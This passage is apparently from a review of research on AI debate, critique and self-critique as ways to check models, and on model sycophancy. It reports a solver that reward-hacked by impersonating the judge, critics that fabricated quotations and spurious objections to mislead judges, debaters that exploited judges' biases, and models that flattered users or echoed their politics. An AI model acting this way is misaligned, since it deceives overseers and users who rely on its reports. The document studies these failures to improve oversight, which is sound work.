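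Under the ordinary method, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. This is reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of doing the task. The solver inserted remarks that impersonated the judge, and by 60% of the way through training almost every solution contained them. The judge's written verdicts shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

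With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and the solver kept its accuracy. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the ordinary method and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap (2.1 of 4.7 points). Preventing the decline matters more than the small gain at the peak, because developers can't tell when to stop training if nobody knows the right answers.

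Training also overrode the models' instructions. Solvers told to give wrong answers learned to solve the problems correctly, apparently because that was the easier way to win. This supports the central claim, at least for mathematics. But critics told to confirm correct solutions learned to attack them. They pointed out steps the solver had skipped and complained about ambiguous wording. With a weaker judge, they invented quotations and claimed that the solver had misread the question.

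Without a word limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing at length, so the researchers limited it to between 50 and 150 words. They think that without a restriction of this kind, debate training teaches models to exploit the judge by default. They also describe a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious criticisms.

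#### Whether training adds strength

The simulated opponents in role-play often conceded too soon, but training clearly fixes that. The critic that Kenton and colleagues trained conceded often at first and rarely by the end of training. It is less clear that training improves the critic's arguments.

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitated training in 2026 by having Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each of 28 problems and 50 critiques of each solution, then favouring those that best persuaded a judge. Without a critic, choosing solutions this way sometimes made them less accurate. Adding a critic generally helped, but choosing its most effective critiques made no clear difference. For most of the problems, prompting a critic was enough without selecting among its critiques.

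Kenton and colleagues found the opposite in preliminary tests, where a critic that didn't learn alongside the solver did not improve on the ordinary method. Both results may be right, since picking the best of ten or twenty solutions tests a critic only lightly, while thousands of training steps give a solver time to discover what a fixed critic always misses. Arcadia Alignment also suggests that training the critic may help only once the solver has learned to exploit a prompted critic.

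The judge limits what training a model to win debates can achieve. Kenton and colleagues found that a critic learned to classify solutions correctly when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth. The critic could evidently recognise many mistakes that it couldn't get the judge to accept. Training to win therefore teaches a model to persist and adapt, but it teaches sound argument only where the judge rewards it. An opponent trained this way would never give in, so it would help a user test an argument but wouldn't show when the argument had succeeded.

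### Debaters who exploit the judge

Human judges can also be manipulated. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had models debate who was guilty in detective stories with known solutions. They then rewrote one side's arguments to add jargon, length or logical fallacies, or to exploit judges' tendency to favour what they hear first. Each of 369 people judged one debate. The rewriting moved verdicts towards the altered side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether that side was right or wrong. The study was too small to show which tricks worked.

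The researchers kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six model judges, so the figure doesn't apply to rhetoric in general, though a debater trained to win would select its arguments in much the same way. A bigger limitation is that they left the other side's speeches unchanged, so the opponent couldn't point out the fallacy or translate the jargon, as an opponent in a debate is meant to do. The experiment shows that judges are vulnerable to these tricks, but it didn't test how vulnerable they remain when the opponent can answer.

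Judges' errors do the most damage when they are systematic. According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) show in theory that such errors could let dishonest debaters win, and suggest that a diverse jury might reduce the risk. If three judges are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 78% of the time when their mistakes are independent, but only 70% when they all fail on the same questions. A trained debater then has an incentive to steer towards those questions.

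Carro and colleagues tested juries of people and of models. Groups of people who voted after reading a debate improved from 43.1% to 62.5%, and discussing it first added nothing. Seven-judge panels that mixed five models gained six points from discussion, while panels made of copies of one model gained nothing. But different models can still make the same mistakes. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best jury of three small models was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge, because the top judges shared most of their mistakes.

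### Controversial claims and questions of value

Carro and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Rahman and colleagues on claims about COVID-19 and climate change, which are controversial but have correct answers. It compared judges who held mainstream views with sceptics. Debate beat consultancy here too. Human judges gained less than in the later study, though they started from a higher accuracy. Model judges with personas did better than both human judges and models without personas, so a persona prompt may be useful for the judge as well as the opponent.

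Rahman and colleagues needed claims that reliable sources could settle, and Carro and colleagues left out questions of value for a similar reason. A debate about a question of value might change people's minds, but nobody could measure whether their judgment had improved. Kenton and colleagues also warn that without an objective answer, a judge may find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from flattery or a plausible story.

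The street-closure example raises a factual question about how much traffic will move to the side streets and a value question about whether quieter shopping is worth the bakery's lost deliveries. The answer to the value question depends partly on what the people affected care about. A model arguing for the shop owners might say that compensation would satisfy them when they want the town to keep its earlier promise. Neither the judge nor the other debater can discover this misrepresentation from the transcript, so fidelity matters here too. This kind of error is likely, because models simulating the public's comments on regulations made far fewer arguments from values than real commenters did.

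Training a model to win debates could make it more persuasive but less faithful to the party it represents. If a council officer judges the debates, a model speaking for the shop owners will learn to make whichever arguments council officers find persuasive, perhaps about procedure and cost, even if the shop owners would not make them. The town could instead have models debate the traffic forecast, where errors can be checked against a count of cars, and ask the shop owners themselves what they would accept.

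## Self-critique and models that argue against their user

In self-critique, a user asks a chatbot for a plan and then asks the same chatbot what is wrong with it. She can also paste in her own plan and ask for objections, in which case the model has to argue against the person whose approval it was trained to seek. In both cases, the criticism improves the plan only if the model identifies the flaw, points it out regardless of whose plan it is, and gets someone to revise the plan.

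### The loop of answer, critique and revision

A model drafting a leaflet for the town might write that the street closure won't delay ambulances, flag the claim as unsupported, and either find evidence for it or cut it. It can then check the new draft the same way.

AI companies developed the method largely for training models. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to criticise summaries, and people who read the critiques found about 50% more flaws than people working alone. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, from the same year, removed the human reader. A model answered harmful requests, criticised its answers against written principles and revised them, and Anthropic then trained the model on the revisions. In 2024, OpenAI trained CriticGPT to find bugs in code. On naturally occurring bugs, reviewers preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time, though it also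 reported bugs that didn't exist.

Constitutional AI also tested revisions made without a critique. Critiquing first helped small models but made no noticeable difference for large ones, and many of the critiques were inaccurate or overstated. A better revision is therefore weak evidence that the model correctly identified what was wrong with its first draft.

Mistakes in reasoning are often harder to spot than harmful content. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) cites work by Huang and colleagues (2024) in which models couldn't reliably correct their own reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes made it worse. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) splits self-correction into detecting that an answer is wrong, locating the error and fixing it, and a model can fail at any of these steps.

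*Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) tested ten newer agents that carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. The agents checked their results more than 99% of the time, and 93% of the errors they reported were real. But the checks missed nearly four in ten wrong results, so only about half of the results that passed were correct. The agents also failed to fix many of the errors they found.

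*VeriHarness* (2026) gives several reasons why a model can catch its own mistakes. Its attempts at a task may disagree, which shows it where to look. Checking one claim in a finished answer is also a narrower job than writing the answer, and the model can look up evidence that it didn't use the first time. For example, if three drafts of the leaflet give three different ambulance times, the model can look up the right one.

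An extra round of checking may add little for models that already check as they go. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of answers by Qwen3 models and 73% of answers by DeepSeek's reasoning models, compared with 1% to 2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

### Errors that the critic shares

Suppose a model gets 20% of questions wrong. If its critic misses half of those errors and the model fixes the rest, 10% of the answers are still wrong. If the critic misses 90% of the errors, 18% of the answers are still wrong.

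Those figures hold only if the critic never objects to a right answer. If it objects to 10% of the right answers and the model changes its answer each time, another 8% of all answers become wrong (0.8 × 0.1). The critic that misses half of the errors then leaves 18% of answers wrong, and the one that misses 90% leaves 26% wrong, compared with 20% when there is no critic.

How much a critic misses depends partly on whether it makes the same mistakes as the model it is checking. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for two models that judge the same false claims. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the shares of those claims that each model wrongly accepts, and *ρ* the correlation between their errors. The share that both accept is

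p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If both models accept 20% of the false claims and their errors are independent, they both accept only 4%. If they make exactly the same errors, the correlation *ρ* is 1 and they both accept all 20%. If the second model is a critic that is as accurate as the first but misses half of the first model's errors, *ρ* is 0.375, since 0.04 + 0.375 × 0.16 = 0.10.

Gorbett and colleagues measured this overlap for 15 open models with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters. Using simple classifiers that read each model's internal activity, they found that disagreement between two models exposed only about 40% of the more accurate model's errors. At that rate, 12% of answers would still be wrong in the example. They also compared the models' own yes-or-no answers. On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that a typical pair of models both accepted were false. The models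 answered without reasoning first, so today's best models would probably do better, but agreement between two models is weak evidence that a claim is true.

The same researchers describe a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. A user can ask both models whether 61 is smaller than 72 and, separately, whether it is larger. If both models answer yes to both questions, they share an error. The user could similarly ask whether the closure will raise the shops' takings and, in a new conversation, whether it will lower them. The test can't detect an error when both models consistently give the same wrong answer.

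Shared errors may become more of a problem as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more closely correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer. Song's *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites that paper as finding that when two models on one leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. On a four-option question, two models choosing wrong answers at random would match a third of the time. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that mistakes grow more similar as models become more capable.

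Better models can be worth having even if their critics catch a smaller share of their errors. If the error rate falls from 20% to 10% while the share of errors the critic misses rises from 50% to 80%, the share of answers that stay wrong falls from 10% to 8%. But the critic then removes only 2 percentage points of error instead of 10.

The remaining errors are also likely to be the difficult ones. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 checked their own and one another's solutions to hard mathematics problems. All three spotted errors by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of them, more easily than errors by the other two. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both did worst at finding errors in Gemini's solutions. This fits the suggestion in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* that stronger models make deeper errors, which are harder to correct.

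### When the work is the model's own

A model might recognise an error in someone else's work and let the same error pass in its own. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested this by planting identical errors either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. The blind spot is the share of its ability to correct errors that the model loses when the error is in its own reply:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in its own reply) / (accuracy after an error in the user's message)

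For example, a model that reaches the right answer 80% of the time after a user's error and 28% after its own has a blind spot of 65%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89%. Tsui attributes the blind spot to training examples that almost never show anyone correcting themselves. The examples used to train reasoning models contain many such corrections, so the blind spot is probably smaller in most current models.

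These errors were planted, and the models had often shown they could correct them. When Tsui also presented errors that models had made on their own as the user's, the models caught only 4% to 11% of them. Moving an answer into the user's message therefore helps a little with natural mistakes, but the model misses most of them wherever they appear.

Other experiments also suggest that a model knowing it wrote something is a minor problem. In *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026), models that had written a draft rejected verified improvements to it 15.3% of the time, compared with 20.4% for models that hadn't. The difference could be due to chance, and the results are consistent with models that wrote the draft being at most about 3 percentage points more likely to reject improvements. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues found in *Self-Attribution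 Bias* (2026) that models rate an action more favourably when it appears in their own earlier turn, but that simply telling them they wrote it has little effect.

Hiding the author doesn't solve the problem either. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models checked answers to questions about medical images without knowing which model had written them. Each was more likely to accept a wrong answer if it had produced that answer itself, even after the researchers allowed for how readily it accepted errors in general and how convincing each model's errors were. The researchers think this may be partly because a model has the same blind spots when checking an answer as when writing it, or because the style is familiar.

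### When the work or the opinion is the user's

Telling a model that the user wrote something, or likes it, has a clearer effect on its feedback. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, asked GPT-5.4-mini for feedback on arguments, mathematical work and poems, with and without a remark from the user. They ran the model once with no special instruction and once with an instruction to put accuracy ahead of agreement. The table shows how often the feedback was more positive with the remark than without it, excluding ties. If the remark made no difference, the figure would be 50%.

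| User's remark begins | No instruction | Told to put accuracy first |
|---|---|---|
| "I really like" | 94.7% | 65.2% |
| "I wrote" | 79.5% | 64.4% |
| "I did not write" | 45.6% | 48.0% |
| "I really dislike" | 2.2% | 7.1% |

Presenting the work as a stranger's made almost no difference, so someone who wants frank comments on her own plan can say she didn't write it, or not mention the author. The user's feelings about the work mattered even more than who wrote it. She could get harsher comments by claiming to dislike her plan, but then the model would only be agreeing with her, and the extra faults it listed might not be real.

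The wording of a prompt also affects how sycophantic a model is. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) cites research by Wang and colleagues (2025) in which users' opinions could override models' learned knowledge, whether or not the users claimed to be experts. First-person opinions had more effect than third-person ones. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) describes an experiment in which models were more sycophantic in reply to statements than to questions. "Will the closure delay ambulances?" should therefore draw a more independent answer than "I don't think the closure will delay ambulances."

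#### What a user's politics changes

A model may also adjust its opinions to what it can infer about the user. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models 500 survey questions on which American Democrats and Republicans differ most. When the models had no information about who was asking, their answers were closer to Democrats' answers on 70% to 77% of the questions. When the question began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view", that share fell to between 14% and 43%. When a progressive Democrat was asking, it rose to between 85% and 93%.

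The opening words "As a conservative Republican" are ambiguous because a model could read them as an instruction to answer like one. But Törnberg and Schimmel found a weaker form of the same pattern when the person asking was a researcher at a conservative or progressive think tank, and that wording doesn't have this ambiguity.

The models moved much further towards the conservative than towards the progressive, partly because they had less room to move left. They may also have treated an unidentified person as progressive. When asked which answer that person wanted to hear, they picked the Democrats' preferred answer 75% of the time. A conservative who states his politics before asking for an opinion on his tax plan will therefore probably hear more agreement than if he hadn't stated them. A progressive may hear a lot of agreement either way.

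In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) tested whether simulated users with assigned politics could persuade open Qwen and Llama models in five-turn arguments. Each kind of user argued for both conservative and progressive positions. For example, a left-leaning user might oppose a tax rise because it burdens workers, and a right-leaning one because it gives the state too much power.

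The models accepted left-leaning users' arguments 13.6 percentage points more often than right-leaning users' arguments for the same positions. The two groups' arguments differed, so the models may have been responding to the reasoning rather than to the person giving it. The models also accepted arguments for progressive positions more often than arguments for conservative ones. The acceptance rates were 40% and 7% in the first turn, and rose to 68% and 27% by the fifth.

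These models would be tougher opponents for right-leaning users than for left-leaning ones. This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that models adapt to conservatives, because a model can give a conservative the survey answer he expects and still resist his argument for it. The two experiments also used different models. Further training on articles from Grokipedia, xAI's online encyclopedia, eliminated the preference for left-leaning users in the smaller Qwen3 model, while training on Wikipedia's articles on the same subjects left a 13-point gap.

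A model's firmness also varies by topic. In *Testing Conviction*, Kabir, Esterling and Dong (2025) gave 12 models arguments for and against 19 statements about economic policy. Individual models kept between 58% and 95% of their opinions. A model might defend private health care firmly but give way easily on progressive taxation. A user who wins an argument with a model may therefore have chosen a topic on which it gives way easily. Simulated characters, too, sometimes concede for reasons unrelated to the user's case.

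### How people rate a model that disagrees with them

Even when a model raises an objection, the user may not reconsider. Naveed and Fain had 200 people in the United States discuss three policies with GPT-5.4-mini: stricter moderation of social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. Some people used the model with no special instructions, and others used versions told to agree with them mildly or strongly. A fourth version was told to put accuracy first and to disagree where appropriate while staying respectful.

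People liked the accuracy-first version least. On five-point scales, they rated it about 0.8 points lower than the ordinary model for respect, 0.6 lower for satisfaction and 0.5 lower for trust. But it was the most accurate version in a separate test, in which a simulated user repeatedly argued for wrong answers to factual questions. It was still right 82% of the time at the end, compared with 60% for the ordinary model and 9% for the version told to agree strongly. All four versions did about equally well on a general knowledge test without any pressure.

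The versions told to agree didn't get better ratings than the ordinary model, seemingly because the ordinary model was already very agreeable. On a test of social situations, it accepted users' assumptions without question in about half of its replies.

People changed their ratings of the policies in roughly 37% of discussions with each version. But their confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the accuracy-first version, compared with 3.6% with the ordinary version. Some of the rating changes made opinions stronger, in 19% of discussions with the accuracy-first version and 28% with the ordinary one, though the researchers didn't test that difference. The objections may have made people less certain without persuading them of another view.

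A second study had a similar result. In it, 198 people wrote complaint emails and revised them after feedback. People who had the accuracy-first version added an average of 15 words, compared with 9 for people who had the ordinary model, but their final emails weren't measurably better. The emails were short and simple, so there may not have been much to improve.

These ratings don't show that people prefer wrong answers, because the ratings came from policy discussions and the accuracy scores came from a different test. People may also have disliked the model's tone more than its disagreement, and none of them had asked for an opponent. By contrast, the design students who faced Han and Martelaro's deliberately harsh agent were trying to improve a plan, and they reworked it.

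Low ratings matter even if the objections are useful, because developers use people's preferences to train models. Naveed and Fain cite evidence that people sometimes prefer agreement to accuracy when they compare answers. They also describe work by Rathje and colleagues in which political conversations with sycophantic models made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. Training a model on the approval of people who didn't want an argument would make it worse at arguing with users who want to be challenged.

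### Changing the critic's context, identity or information

The easiest remedy is to start a new conversation and paste in only the finished work. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song tested this on 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6 (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), each with five planted errors. Song scored the reviews by F1, which penalises both missed errors and false alarms. A review in a new conversation scored 28.6%, and a second review in the original conversation scored 21.7%. A single review in the original conversation scored 27.1%, too close to 28.6% to show a difference.

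So someone who wants a second opinion from the same model should ask for it in a new conversation, but a new conversation may not improve the first opinion. The study's texts and list of errors were in Korean, but many of the new-conversation reviews were in English, so the program that matched faults to errors may have undercounted the errors those reviews caught. Claude also planted the errors, so they may not resemble the mistakes it makes naturally.

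Using a different model has better support, although the benefit may come from that model's ability. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song compared pairs of reviews of the same 30 pieces. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the planted errors, while two reviews by Claude found 42.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 52% on nearly the same set, and the mixed pair's lead over them could be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small model, scored no higher than Claude reviewing its own work.

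The different model also made mistakes of its own. About 9% of the false alarms from other companies' models came from gaps in their knowledge, most often when they claimed that a feature or tool of Claude's didn't exist. The two reviewers in the mixed pair missed many of the same errors. Together they found 57% of the errors, but would have found about 64% if their misses had been independent.

Studies disagree about how much a critic from another model family helps. Lu, Teehan and colleagues had 37 models check solutions to math, logic and general knowledge problems. They measured a checker's benefit as the accuracy of the answers it accepts minus the accuracy of all the answers. If 60% of a model's answers are right, and 75% of the ones the checker accepts are right, the benefit is 15 points. Models gained most from checkers in other families and least from checking themselves. More accurate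 models were no better at improving their own answers, but they were more useful as checkers for models from other families.

Gorbett and colleagues found a much smaller advantage. Choosing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 by one measure, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and by another measure that share rose slightly. The formula explains why the gain is small. If two models each accept 20% of false claims, lowering the correlation by that much reduces the share both accept from 9.8% to 8.2%, while halving the critic's error rate would reduce it much more.

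The results conflict less than they seem to, because Gorbett and colleagues compared models from the same family with models from different families but never paired a model with itself. The clearest contrast in the other study was between self-checking and checking by an outsider. The tasks also differed, since a checker reading a worked solution can find a faulty step, whereas the models in the later study only judged single claims. A user with a choice of critics should therefore pick the most capable one, and prefer one from another family when two are about equally good. A copy of the same model can still help someone less capable. In Elasky and colleagues' experiment, for example, a single critique did nearly as well as a full debate.

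Hiding authorship helps most when the user is the author, because leaving out "I wrote this" is easy and removes a large bias in the feedback. When the model is the author, hiding that fact doesn't remove its blind spots. Telling the model to put accuracy first also helps, but even then GPT-5.4-mini gave warmer feedback to users who said they liked or had written the work.

None of these remedies gives the critic new information about the people who will object. The user can supply it by pasting in what those people have written. Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) provide some indirect evidence in *MILLSTONE* that models would use it. They gave nine models human-written arguments on 107 disputed issues, and the models changed their stance on many of them. Without any arguments in the prompt, Claude Opus 4 refused to take a side on gun control 83% of the time. It refused far less often on such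 topics when the prompt included arguments, even balanced ones.

That shows that opponents' texts can move a model off its default position, but not that the model will then raise more of the opponents' objections. Arguments against banning TikTok even made a small Llama model 12 points more favourable to a ban. In earlier experiments, past posts made imitations of X users more partisan than the users were, and facts from comments on other regulations made GPT-5's objections more accurate but reduced their coverage.

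The texts should therefore concern the dispute at hand and come from more than one kind of opponent. For the town, the most useful are probably the letters residents wrote after the last closure, because they mention the broken promise.
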